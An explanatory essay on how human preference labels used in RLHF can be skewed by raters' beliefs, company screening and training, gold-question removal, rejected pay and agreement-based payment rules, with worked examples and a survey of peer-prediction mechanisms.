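A parent who crosses on red when alone may wait for green when a child is watching. Perhaps the parent sees no point in waiting on an empty road but thinks children should learn the rule. Or perhaps the parent has always believed people should wait, usually ignores this out of impatience, and acts on it when it matters more. The ultimatum experiments can be read in the same two ways.

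On the first reading, participants were following a norm about how an AI should behave, which may differ from what they would accept for themselves. Someone can be happy to take $2 and still think an AI shouldn't offer so little. Treiman and colleagues lean towards this reading when they write that behaviour during training "does not necessarily align with baseline preferences". If they are right, people who know they are training an AI will give developers a distorted picture of how people normally bargain.

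On the second reading, the ordinary choices are the distorted ones. A person may accept $2 because it is free money and the matter isn't worth any thought. If an AI will apply what it learns to other people, the same person has a better reason to ask what a decent offer would be, and the answer may be closer to what they really value. The 2023 paper also supports this reading, since its conclusion describes people as training AI "based on their preferences", and in this case they preferred the AI to be fair.

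The later session fits the second reading fairly well, because people who had worked out what they thought was fair would have no reason to change their minds when the training stopped. But habit or a wish to appear consistent would have the same effect. The 2025 experiments seem to count against the second reading, because the researchers conclude that participants relied more on intuition than on deliberation. However, they treated deliberation as trying to make as much money as possible. A participant could think carefully, see that accepting low offers pays better, and still decide that fairness matters more.

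Asking participants for their reasons would have helped, but the researchers in the 2024 study didn't, according to WashU's news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. In the article, Kool suggests that participants may not have been thinking about the AI's future, and that the training may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The 2023 paper proposes telling participants how the AI will use their choices, which would at least show whether they adjust to its purpose.

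Someone who labels chatbot answers faces a similar choice. A rater who would prefer the blunt headache answer might choose the cautious one, even without considering the company's wishes, because the chatbot will give similar advice to thousands of people, some of whom have a serious illness. The label is then a poor record of which answer the rater would like to receive, but it may accurately show which answer the rater thinks a chatbot should give. Either preference could reasonably count as the rater's own value, so a requester has to decide which one to ask for.

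### Beliefs about what the AI can do

A rater's choice can also depend on how capable they think the AI is. Two people who both want a self-driving car to be quick and safe may disagree about a fast manoeuvre because one of them trusts the car to carry it out. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, build this into the formula for raters' choices:

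$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[G(A) - G(B)]\big)$$

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, and $\alpha$ is how reliably the rater picks the option that looks better to them. But $G$ measures how good each option's actions are if the AI behaves after training as the rater expects. In an example from the paper, a safe action scores 0, while a risky action leads to a second decision that scores 10 if the AI gets it right and −10 if it gets it wrong. If the rater thinks the AI will get it wrong with probability $p$, the risky action is worth $10(1-p) - 10p = 10 - 20p$. The risky action is therefore worth 6 to a rater who expects mistakes 20% of the time and −4 to one who expects them 70% of the time, so the two would choose differently even though they want the same outcome.

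Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect real choices. They recruited 259 people online and analysed the answers of 138 after attention checks and balancing the groups. One group first watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and left less room for error.

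People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

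The researchers asked both groups that saw a video which skills the car still needed to learn, and raters who had just watched it crash could easily have concluded that the researchers wanted safer driving. The experiment shows that information about an AI's abilities can change preference labels, but some of the change may be a demand effect.

Raters' wrong beliefs can also make the trained AI worse. Dandekar and colleagues simulated raters who judged routes across a grid with cliffs, for an AI that sometimes moved at random. When the AI moved at random half the time, training on labels from raters who expected no random moves gave an average score of −8.45, compared with −7.36 when the raters knew the true rate. But accurate beliefs didn't always help. When the AI moved at random 10% of the time, raters who expected no random moves produced a score of 3.11, compared with 1.47 for raters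 who knew the rate.

In the headache example, a rater who trusts the chatbot to notice warning signs later in the conversation may prefer the blunt answer, while one who expects it to miss them may prefer the cautious answer. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about an AI's known limitations, or regularly showing them how the latest version behaves. Otherwise, raters who remember an older, weaker chatbot may keep choosing cautious answers when they are no longer needed.

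## Screening, training and rejection of raters

A company can also get the labels it wants by hiring people who already agree with it, in which case every label can be sincere. After hiring raters, it can train them, check their labels against its own, remove those who keep diverging and, on some platforms, refuse to pay for work it doesn't like. Training and the threat of lost pay can lead raters to choose answers they otherwise wouldn't.

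### OpenAI's entry test

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives an unusually full account of how a company chose its raters. OpenAI assessed candidates in four ways before hiring its roughly 40 contractors:

| What OpenAI assessed | What candidates did | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging sensitive text | Marked text that could provoke strong negative feelings | 75% agreement with researchers |
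| Ranking outputs | Ranked several outputs for one prompt by overall quality | 75% agreement with researchers |
| Writing sensitive answers | Answered prompts that needed careful handling | Average score of 6 out of 7 from researchers |
| Familiarity with different groups | Said for which topics or cultural groups they could identify sensitive speech | None |

The cutoffs were soft, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively, but they weren't looking only for people like themselves. OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographics, so the fourth criterion was meant to produce a team that could recognise offensive content about many groups.

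A 75% cutoff is also less strict than it sounds. In an earlier project on rating summaries, researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a candidate who just reached the cutoff may have agreed with OpenAI's researchers about as often as researchers agree with one another.

After hiring the contractors, OpenAI trained them, gave them detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. It kept the team small partly to make close communication easier. A researcher's answer in such a room can settle a hard case for everyone who reads it, including raters who would have decided it differently.

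The researchers cited such rulings as one reason for saying they had also aligned InstructGPT to their own preferences. The entry test, too, favors their preferences. Testing raters against the designers' own labels suits the job Coyne describes, in which raters extend the designers' judgment.

### How a test changes labels without changing minds

Suppose 1,000 people apply to compare medical answers. 600 think the cautious headache answer is better (view A), and 400 think the blunt one is (view B). The company holds view A. Its test has ten comparisons, and candidates pass if they match the company on at least eight. In six, one response is plainly wrong and both groups would reject it. The other four resemble the headache question. Everyone answers honestly but makes a mistake on one comparison in ten.

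Someone with view A has a 90% chance of matching the company on each comparison, and so a 93% chance of passing. Someone with view B has the same 90% chance on six comparisons but a 10% chance on the other four, and so a 3% chance of passing. About 558 people with view A pass, and 12 with view B.

| | All applicants | Accepted raters |
|---|---|---|
| Share holding view B | 40% | 2% |
| Share choosing the cautious headache answer | 58% | 88% |
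| Chance that two raters choose the same answer | 51% | 79% |
| Cautious answer's lead in a reward model | 0.3 points | 2.0 points |

Nobody has changed their mind, and the accepted raters all report their own values. But the company would be badly wrong to treat their labels as evidence of what applicants as a whole think, let alone people in general.

The size of the shift depends on how many of the test's comparisons divide the two camps. If only one of the ten did, 79% of the people with view B would pass, and the share of cautious labels would rise from 58% to just 61%. A test in which every comparison involves a clear mistake mostly removes careless people, whatever their views.

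The company could get almost the same labels by accepting everyone and training them to apply view A. If all 1,000 people applied it and made slips at the same rate, 90% would choose the cautious answer, but 400 of the 1,000 would be labelling against their own view. Some applicants might also guess what the company wants and give cautious answers to get the job, so passing the test doesn't prove that someone holds view A.

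OpenAI's figures allow a partial check on whether its own screening test had such an effect. The company hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers without giving them the test. The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the unscreened raters. If screening had made raters much more uniform, the screened group should have agreed more often. The unscreened raters also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened ones did.

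These figures provide no evidence that the test narrowed the range of views, but they don't rule it out. Raters can agree with each other without agreeing with the researchers, and OpenAI didn't report how often the unscreened raters agreed with the researchers. If both groups worked from the same instructions, the instructions may have mattered more than the test.

### What other developers have disclosed

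*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its model of that name, describes four tests for choosing annotators. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and the last asked candidates to write responses to prompts. The second and third measured agreement with Meta. In one, candidates answered 42 questions, partly on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, and had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of them. In the other, they answered 31 questions about the quality of responses, which Meta's own team had already answered, and passed if they matched the team's preferences on at least 27 (87%).

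Meta also had reviewers check finished work and approve only what matched its guidelines. They could correct small faults themselves, and they returned work with written feedback if it needed major changes. However, *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) points out that these procedures seem to concern people who wrote example answers, and that it's unclear whether Meta's preference raters went through them.

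Anthropic screened raters less strictly in 2022. According to Chalkidis, it mainly hired US workers with Mechanical Turk's "Master" qualification, picked the most prolific ones and did not filter them by how closely they agreed with the company. It hoped that letting raters interpret helpfulness and harmlessness for themselves would make the data more diverse.

Chalkidis surveyed public documents on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and found that most of the detail comes from these early papers. OpenAI published nothing further about hiring or screening raters for GPT-4 and later models, and Meta published nothing further after Llama 2. The documents on Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen don't cover the subject. For Gemini, Google said that its data met the company's best practices, but described no tests. Anthropic said in its documents for Claude 3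 and Claude 4 that outside data work platforms engage and manage the workers who select preferred outputs.

The survey ends in 2025, but AI companies were becoming less open overall. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reported that they averaged 40 out of 100 on an index of what they disclose, significantly lower than the year before. Some smaller developers disclose more. *PLLuM* (2025), on a family of Polish language models, describes how the project selected outside annotators with sample tasks, then trained them and monitored their work. But outsiders can't tell whether raters for the leading models now face a test like OpenAI's, a stricter one or none.

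### Training people to apply a rule

The effect of training is easier to see when we already know what the raters think is good. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) arranged this by teaching all participants the same scoring system for a simple game. A vehicle crosses a grid, losing 1 point per move and gaining 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants watched two short stretches of driving and said which they preferred.

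The researchers kept the scoring system fixed and tried to change how people used it to form preferences. They used two rules, which define the score $r$ in the Bradley-Terry formula differently.

The first rule, called partial return, sets $r$ to the number of points collected during the stretch. The second sets $r$ to minus the stretch's regret, which is how many points the driver's choices lost compared with the best possible driving.

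For example, suppose vehicle A makes three moves away from the destination and picks up a coin, while B makes three moves towards it. A has −2 points and B has −3, so the first rule favours A by one point. But A is now six squares further from the destination than B. Counting the coin, A's choices have lowered its best possible final score by five points, while B's have not lowered its own. The second rule therefore favours B by five points, even though both rules use the same scoring system.

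The researchers compared each group with a control group that received no such push:

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each stretch's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught people the rule | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught the rule, then switched to a new game | 10 | Significant | None |
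| Reworded the question | 9 | Significant | Small, not significant |

The training resembled what a new rater might go through. Participants learned how to calculate the quantity, saw a detailed worked example, practised with feedback and then labelled 50 pairs. In the first experiment, the researchers displayed the numbers without telling anyone to use them, but participants' choices still moved towards agreement with them.

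The regret training failed when participants applied it to a new game, with a spaceship and different scoring. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since this group reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule than the group trained on partial return. The control group's answers were also fairly close to the regret rule already, which left less room for a shift. Training might similarly fail to carry over between tasks at a company whose raters move between medical questions, poems and computer code.

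In the rewording experiment, the control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about outcomes had a significant effect. In another version, where tunnels moved the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with". They meant this wording to favour a third rule, based on where the vehicle ended up. The only significant shift was towards regret, so wording can affect answers in ways the requester didn't intend.

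The groups were small, and the significance tests treated each label as a separate observation even though each person gave dozens of them. A few people's habits could have influenced the results more than the tests allow for. The experiment does show that people who agree completely on what counts as a good result can give different preference labels, depending on their training. It doesn't show anyone giving up a personal value, because the researchers gave participants their goal.

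Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend this kind of influence as a way to improve the data. Developers' algorithms assume that raters follow a certain rule, and a reward model can learn the raters' goals more accurately if they do. This worked in most of the experiments, but a reward model learned from people trained on partial return did worse than one learned from the control group.

### Gold questions and removal

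Many requesters keep testing raters after hiring them by mixing gold questions, whose answers are fixed in advance, into the ordinary work. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of the sentiment of comments about Bangladesh's July uprising, annotators had to reach a kappa of 0.65 to start, and all 14 did. Gold questions then made up 2% of their work. If an annotator's agreement fell too low, the researchers paused them, retrained them on the relevant ambiguous cases and tested them again before letting them continue. They also reviewed that annotator's recent batches and had comments relabelled where necessary.

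People's own readings are most likely to differ on ambiguous cases, so retraining annotators on these cases can remove real disagreement along with mistakes. The project did keep the original labels for comments on which two annotators disagreed, so its records still show some of the disagreement.

*D2VBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle everyday value dilemmas, required annotators to have "no obvious value biases". Candidates had to label 50 samples and reach a kappa above 0.75 with the gold answers. Training then included practice rounds that annotators could repeat until their labels were consistent enough. An annotator who at first disagrees with the gold answers can pass such rounds by learning to predict them.

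*How Humans Help LLMs* proves that a requester who knows only how often a rater matches an expert can't do better than a simple cutoff. But the cutoff treats dissent and carelessness alike. On 50 gold comparisons, a conscientious rater who disagrees with the expert only about caution, in ten of them, scores 80%. A rater who answers 30 correctly and flips a coin for the other 20 also averages 80%.

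Attention tests avoid much of this problem if they have answers that no attentive person would dispute. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected preferences from people in several countries, made 9.4% of its training tasks attention tests and removed anyone who failed two or more. Annotators worked in groups of 500 from one country and language, and a group could move on to the main task only after passing 85% of its tests. Annotators also gave written reasons, which auditors graded for quality, so the auditors' own judgment had some influence.

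Entry tests can remove most candidates. For *EgoNormia* (2025), a test of whether AI models understand social norms, 33% of 350 people passed a screening that included identifying the best action in a situation. *HREF* (2024), which collected preferences between chatbot responses, kept 16 of 50 candidates. These tests also checked basic competence, so it isn't clear how many people failed because they disagreed with the expected answers.

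Later removals may matter much less. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), the team managing 47 annotators could exclude people for reasons including low agreement with the others, and it excluded one. Restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%.

### Rejected work

A requester on Mechanical Turk can refuse to pay for finished work without giving a reason, and still keep the work. The refusal also lowers the worker's approval rating. *Boomerang* (2019) notes that ratings on the site are often above 97% regardless of the quality of the work, so a selective requester has to require a very high rating. *HREF* and *Trust or Escalate* (2024), which both collected comparisons of AI responses through the research platform Prolific, required approval ratings of about 99%.

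A single rejected batch can disqualify a worker from tasks that require a 99% approval rate. If a worker has 1,000 approved tasks and no rejections, a rejected batch of 20 lowers their rate to 98%. They then need another 980 approvals in a row to get back to 99%.

In *Taking a HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) studied how workers deal with the risk of rejection. They analysed 1,092 comments by 391 American workers about Mechanical Turk's terms of use, and 437 of the comments concerned rejection. Workers accepted that careless or dishonest work deserved to be rejected. But they also described rejections that came from faulty task designs, unclear standards or requesters who gave no reason and didn't reply to questions.

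Many workers protected themselves by avoiding unfamiliar requesters and sharing warnings about bad ones. They also looked for short tasks with clear standards. One wanted clear standards so that workers could "complete a task the way the Requester wants them to". Another used a character counter to exceed the required minimum by 50 characters. Some spent hours researching how to avoid unfair rejections.

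These workers were commenting on the site's rules, often on the clauses about rejection, so the comments probably overstate how much time they spend worrying about rejection. McInnis and colleagues also didn't test whether the threat of rejection changes which answer workers judge to be better. Still, a worker who fears losing pay has a good reason to look for the requester's standard, and a comparison of two chatbot answers seldom has an obvious one. If such workers avoid vague tasks, the threat also affects who rates the answers.

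The workers surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) were similarly frustrated by unexplained rejections, and preferred reliable, reasonable pay to very high but uncertain pay. They considered some common quality checks biased and largely ineffective, including the Master qualification that Anthropic had used. They also reported frequently lying on demographic questions, which makes it harder for requesters to use those questions to assemble a varied group of raters.

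Nineteen of OpenAI's contractors answered an anonymous survey. Of these, 17 agreed that the pay was fair, and all 19 said the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do.

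## Payment for matching other raters

Under a payment rule called output agreement, a requester gives several raters the same question and pays them when their answers match. This lets the requester check their work without knowing the right answer, which seems useful for preference labels, since nobody knows in advance which of two chatbot answers is better. But it also rewards raters for predicting each other, so a rater who expects the others to disagree with them can earn more by giving an answer they don't believe.

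### The ESP game

The best-known early use was the ESP game, a 2003 online game described in von Ahn and Dabbish's *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*. It paired strangers at random and showed both players the same picture. They couldn't communicate, and they scored points once both had typed the same word. Each pair had two and a half minutes to agree on words for as many pictures as possible.

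Players were told to "think like each other", not to describe the picture, but they usually typed words that described it because the picture was all they had in common. In four months, 13,630 people produced nearly 1.3 million labels.

Players also had a reason to choose obvious words. A player who recognised a rare breed of dog did better to type "dog". To get more specific labels, the designers banned words that earlier pairs had agreed on for the same picture. Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic argue in *Rethinking the ESP Game* that the game still encouraged obvious labels, which software could often have worked out from the existing ones.

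Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, show that this is true of the payment rule in general. The rule rewards raters for reporting common knowledge, meaning what they all know, all know that the others know, and so on. Suppose a nurse rating the headache answers knows that the painkiller in the blunt one is risky for some people. If few other raters know this, the nurse earns more by ignoring it.

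### When honesty pays

If a match pays $C$ cents, a rater who holds view $x$ and gives answer $y$ can expect to earn

$$C \cdot \Pr(\text{a peer answers } y \mid \text{own view is } x)$$

as *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) shows for a payment of 1. The best response is therefore the answer that a peer is most likely to give. The rater's own view affects the choice only as evidence of what other people think.

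Raters who are paid for matching a peer can expect to earn the most by answering honestly if holding a view makes them think it is the most common one. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) calls such views "self-dominating" and describes the assumption that raters' views are like this as a strong one. With two possible answers, raters must think a peer is more likely than not to share their view. With three, a 40% chance is enough if the other two answers have chances of 35% and 25%.

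Suppose a match pays 10 cents, and a rater prefers the blunt headache answer (view B) but thinks there is a 60% chance that a peer will choose the cautious one (view A). The rater can expect to earn 4 cents on average by choosing the blunt answer and 6 by choosing the cautious one. A rater who holds view A and has the same expectation about the peer can expect to earn 6 cents on average by answering honestly. The payment therefore gives only raters who believe they are in the minority a reason to misreport their preference.

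Some requesters compare each answer with the majority of the other raters' answers. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) distinguishes this variant from matching one random peer. Using the majority increases the pressure to conform. If nine other raters each choose the cautious answer with probability 0.6, independently of one another, there is a 73% chance that most of them choose it. The rater with view B now expects 2.7 cents for answering honestly and 7.3 cents for conforming.

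### How minority views disappear from the labels

Suppose 60 of 100 raters hold view A and prefer the cautious answer, while 40 hold view B and prefer the blunt one. If all of them answered honestly, a reward model would score the cautious answer 0.4 points higher. If 28 of the 40 realise they are in the minority and choose the better-paid answer, the company will record 88 cautious labels and 12 blunt ones, and the gap will grow to 2.0 points. If all 40 do so, none of the labels will record view B.

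Conforming also becomes more profitable as more raters do it. When 88% of raters choose the cautious answer, a rater earns an average of 8.8 cents for choosing it, compared with 1.2 cents for choosing the blunt one.

Raters can also misjudge what the others think, as in pluralistic ignorance. Paying them to match would then lead them to give the answer they wrongly believe most others favor. The results would show a majority for that answer, and anyone who saw them would take them as proof that the raters had judged correctly.

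People often treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so raters who are paid for matching others still have some reason to answer honestly. But *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that this incentive can fail when opinions are more fine-grained than the labels. For example, a rater may find one answer slightly better or far better, while the label records only which one is better.

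In the main example, each rater's impression is the sum of two random numbers, one shared by all raters and one personal. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. An unusual impression is therefore partly a personal quirk, and a rater should expect a peer's impression to be half as far from the average as their own.

To apply this to the headache question, let higher numbers favour caution, and suppose raters prefer the blunt answer when their impression is below −0.5. Over many comparisons like this one, 36% of honest labels would be blunt. A rater at −0.8 prefers the blunt answer but expects a peer to be at about −0.4, on the cautious side of the line, so a cautious label pays better. If everyone reasons this way, only raters below −1 will give a blunt label:

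| What raters assume about their peers | Cutoff for a blunt label | Share of blunt labels |
|---|---|---|
| (Raters simply answer honestly) | −0.5 | 36% |
| Peers use a cutoff of −0.5 | −1 | 24% |
| Peers use a cutoff of −1 | −2 | 8% |
| Peers use a cutoff of −2 | −4 | 0.2% |

Frongillo and colleagues expect a slower shift, in which only the raters closest to the cutoff switch labels at each stage. Everyone still ends up giving the same label, whatever they think. In this example, raters keep answering honestly only if the cutoff is exactly at the average impression, and even a small error starts the shift. Researchers have designed other payment rules to avoid this problem.

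### How people respond to matching bonuses

These calculations assume that raters care only about money and can predict others' answers well. Many people would not misreport an opinion for 2 cents. In Mummolo and Peterson's surveys, a 25-cent bonus for answering as the researchers expected made no detectable difference on average.

In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) tested a matching bonus on Mechanical Turk. Workers counted the cameras, phones and similar devices in a photograph of a crowd. There were 34, but the researchers told some workers that each image showed 60 on average. Anyone who wanted to match the others without much effort could have answered with a number near 60.

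| Payment | Error in the average count, no hint | Error in the average count, false hint |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents for any answer | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| 1 cent, plus 4 cents for matching another worker to within one | 0.3 | 3.3 |

The bonus did not draw workers towards the false hint. If anything, they resisted it better, though the difference between 5.6 and 3.3 was not statistically significant ($p = 0.13$). Faltings and colleagues also cite an experiment by Huang and Fu, in which workers counted the nouns in a list. Bonuses for matching a random peer improved accuracy more than bonuses based on known correct answers did.

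But counting has a right answer, so people who count carefully are likely to match each other. A rater with view B is no more likely to match a peer after thinking harder about the headache answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence for matching bonuses on factual tasks, but it provides little evidence about matters of opinion.

Lasecki, Homan and Bigham (2018) used a task with more room for opinion in *Tuning the Diversity of Open-Ended Responses From the Crowd*. They recruited 111 Mechanical Turk workers to describe five deliberately vague images. Each worker saw the descriptions so far and could propose a new one, vote for an existing one or abstain. Abstaining always paid 2 cents, but proposing or voting earned a bonus only if the chosen description ended up with the most votes. The researchers hid the vote counts so that workers couldn't simply follow the majority, but they acknowledged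 that a strategic worker would still vote for whichever description the others seemed likely to prefer.

Workers chose to make proposals more often when proposals paid more. When a winning proposal paid 20 cents and a winning vote 4 cents, 39% of their choices were proposals, compared with 14% when the researchers swapped the two amounts. Some workers also seem to have cheated. When a winning vote paid 20 cents, workers chose to vote 76 times but cast 124 votes, since they could vote again by pressing the browser's back button. Lasecki and colleagues thought there were too many extra votes to be purely accidental.

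The researchers wondered whether a worker who recognised one of the images as a Robert Frank photograph would mention it, given that the average voter wouldn't know. In at least one round, a detailed description that mentioned a staircase leading up to an ancient aqueduct beat one that correctly placed the ruins in Rome. The building was actually the Colosseum. Lasecki and colleagues suggest that the winner sounded more authoritative. The votes don't show whether workers believed the description or expected it to convince other people.

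### Economists who pay for matching on purpose

In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), Krupka and Weber measured social norms by paying participants to match other people's responses. They define social norms as a group's shared perception of how appropriate different actions are. The payment gave participants a reason "not to reveal their own personal preferences."

The 199 participants, recruited at three universities, read about someone who decides how to divide $10 with a stranger. They rated every possible division on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The researchers then picked one of the rated actions at random and paid $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating matched the most common one in their session. The scale had no neutral option because people might have matched each other by choosing the middle. Many preference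 tasks offer a "no difference" option, which could attract raters for the same reason if their pay depended on agreement.

Half the participants, roughly, read a version in which the decider starts with the whole $10 and can give some away. In the other version, both people start with $5 and the decider can give or take. The possible outcomes are identical, but taking money might seem worse than failing to give it. The ratings, converted to scores from −1 to 1, confirmed this:

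| Stranger ends up with | Decider starts with $10 | Both start with $5 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Krupka and Weber then had 106 other people make the decision with real money. They predicted from the ratings that equal splits would be more common in the version where keeping more than half meant taking from the stranger. Excluding the few people who gave away more than half, 37% split the money equally in that version and 17% in the other.

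To estimate how much the norm mattered, they assumed that people choose the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$u(a) = \beta\,\pi(a) + \gamma\,N(a)$$

plus some random variation. Here $\pi(a)$ is the money the decider keeps, $N(a)$ is the action's average rating, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the weights on each. Going from a rating of −1 to a rating of 1 is worth $2\gamma/\beta$ dollars, which came to $5.66. The people who made these decisions had never seen the ratings, so the matching task had evidently measured something that influences behaviour.

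Paying participants to match each other is still a poor way to find out what any one of them thinks. Someone who saw nothing wrong with taking the stranger's money would have earned more by rating it inappropriate, as Krupka and Weber intended. A company that paid preference raters this way would likewise be measuring which answer they think the group considers better.

Later researchers tested whether the ratings depend on who gives them or on the payment. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, got similar ratings from deciders, recipients and uninvolved third parties, so having a stake in the outcome didn't seem to bias the answers. Veselý (2015), in *Elicitation of normative and fairness judgments*, found that people gave virtually the same ratings with and without payment for matching.

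Veselý's question was about what is *socially* appropriate, and people can report a shared norm without being paid to. The result could mean that matching payments are harmless because people report what they would have said anyway, but this may not hold for personal preferences. It would be more telling to ask people which answer they personally prefer, with and without the payment, on a subject where they know most others disagree.

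The wording does seem to matter. Veselý also asked how fair various offers in the ultimatum game were, and these ratings resembled the appropriateness ratings for offers up to an equal split but not for more generous ones. In *Experimental methods*, a review of ways to measure norms, Charness, Dimant and colleagues treat methods based on matching and those based on people's opinions as separate tools, suited to different conditions.

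### Agreement scores in AI preference work

A requester can create a similar incentive without a matching bonus by scoring raters on how often they agree with other raters and giving extra pay or future work only to those who score above a cutoff. Zhang and colleagues note that requesters often prefer cutoffs to payments that rise steadily with the score. With a cutoff, a small difference in agreement can lead to a large difference in income.

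Suppose a rater with view B labels 1,000 comparisons. On 800 easy ones, a peer gives the same label 90% of the time. The other 200 resemble the headache question, and a peer chooses the cautious answer 60% of the time. The rater will agree with peers on about 80% of all comparisons by answering honestly and 84% by conforming. If the cutoff is 82%, an honest rater has about a 4% chance of reaching it, and a conforming rater about 97%.

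Raters who work alone may not know which of their opinions are unusual, and then they can't conform even if they want to. They would learn this from regular feedback on where they differed from the majority.

Some published preference projects scored raters on their agreement with other raters. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* treated low agreement as a reason to exclude an annotator. The entry tests at OpenAI and Meta instead gave people a reason to predict the company's view. Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater, so there was no second label to match.

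Zhang and colleagues mention RLHF as a reason to study payment rules based on agreement, but they don't report that any AI company uses one. Their paper therefore doesn't show how contractors score and pay the people who rate current models. A company could test whether scoring raters on agreement makes minority answers rarer by scoring some raters this way and paying similar raters a flat rate for the same comparisons.

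## Payment rules meant to reward honest answers

Output agreement gives raters who expect to be in the minority a reason to hide their view. Economists and computer scientists have designed other payment rules, known as peer prediction, that also compare raters' answers with each other but aim to reward honest answers from the minority too.

The same example works for all the main rules. Suppose a company's comparisons resemble the headache question and come in two equally common kinds. In one kind, 85% of raters prefer the cautious answer, and in the other, 45% do. Everyone knows these figures but can't tell which kind a particular comparison is. Averaged over both kinds, 65% prefer the cautious answer.

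Raters can treat their own preference as evidence of what a peer prefers. Those who prefer the cautious answer think there is a 71% chance that a peer does too. Those who prefer the blunt answer think there is a 54% chance that a peer prefers the cautious one, so if the company paid them only for matching a peer, they would do best to pick the cautious answer.

### Paying for the forecast behind an answer

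The original rule comes from Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, who use the same percentages in an example about product ratings. The rater only gives an answer. The requester works out what someone with that view should expect a peer to say, and pays for the accuracy of this forecast. One version uses the score

$$S = \ln P(\text{peer's answer} \mid \text{rater's answer})$$

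The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the requester has to add a constant to avoid charging people for their work. Suppose the company pays 15 cents plus 10 times the score:

| Rater picks | Implied forecast | Pay if peer picks cautious | Pay if peer picks blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 71% chance that the peer picks cautious | 11.6 cents | 2.6 cents |
| Blunt | 54% chance that the peer picks cautious | 8.8 cents | 7.3 cents |

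Someone who picks the blunt answer earns slightly more if the peer disagrees. A rater who prefers the blunt answer can expect about 8.1 cents for saying so and 7.5 cents for picking the cautious answer. The logarithmic score rewards honesty because people's expected score is highest when the forecast matches what they believe. Raters don't have to calculate anything, but they have to trust the requester to calculate the payments properly.

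Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning no rater can gain by being the only one to change strategy. But there are other equilibria, such as everyone always picking the cautious answer. Each rater then earns 11.6 cents, and one who switches to the blunt answer earns 8.8. Honest raters average only 8.7 cents, so they would all earn more if they all ignored their own views and picked the cautious answer. Researchers call this an uninformative equilibrium because the labels no longer depend on what the raters think.

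The rule also requires the company to know the 85% and 45% figures and how common each kind of comparison is, and raters have to share these beliefs. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating such figures from past ratings, which would be difficult for a new type of prompt. A nurse who knows that the painkiller in the blunt answer is risky may also be better informed than the company about how other nurses will answer, and could gain by misreporting. The researchers would let raters report such information separately.

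### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, doesn't require the requester to know the percentages. Raters give their own answer and also predict what share of raters will give each answer. A rater who gives answer $k$ receives the score

$$\ln\frac{x_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha \sum_j x_j \ln\frac{y_j}{x_j}$$

Here $x_k$ is the share of raters who gave answer $k$, $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of all raters' predictions of that share, and $y_j$ is this rater's prediction for answer $j$. The first term rewards an answer that is more common than raters predicted. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, rewards accurate predictions.

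Suppose 55% of raters prefer the blunt answer in one comparison. They predict that 46% of raters will prefer it, while the others predict 29%, which gives a geometric mean of 37.5%. The blunt answer is more common than predicted, so it scores $\ln(0.55/0.375)$, or 0.38, while the cautious answer scores −0.30. In the other kind of comparison, where only 15% prefer the blunt answer, it scores −0.73 and the cautious answer scores 0.22.

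A rater who prefers the blunt answer thinks there is a 79% chance that the comparison is of the first kind. On average, this rater earns 0.15 by answering honestly and loses 0.19 by picking the cautious answer, even though the rater thinks there is a 54% chance that any one peer prefers the cautious answer. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than other people do, so they expect the average prediction of how common it is to be too low.

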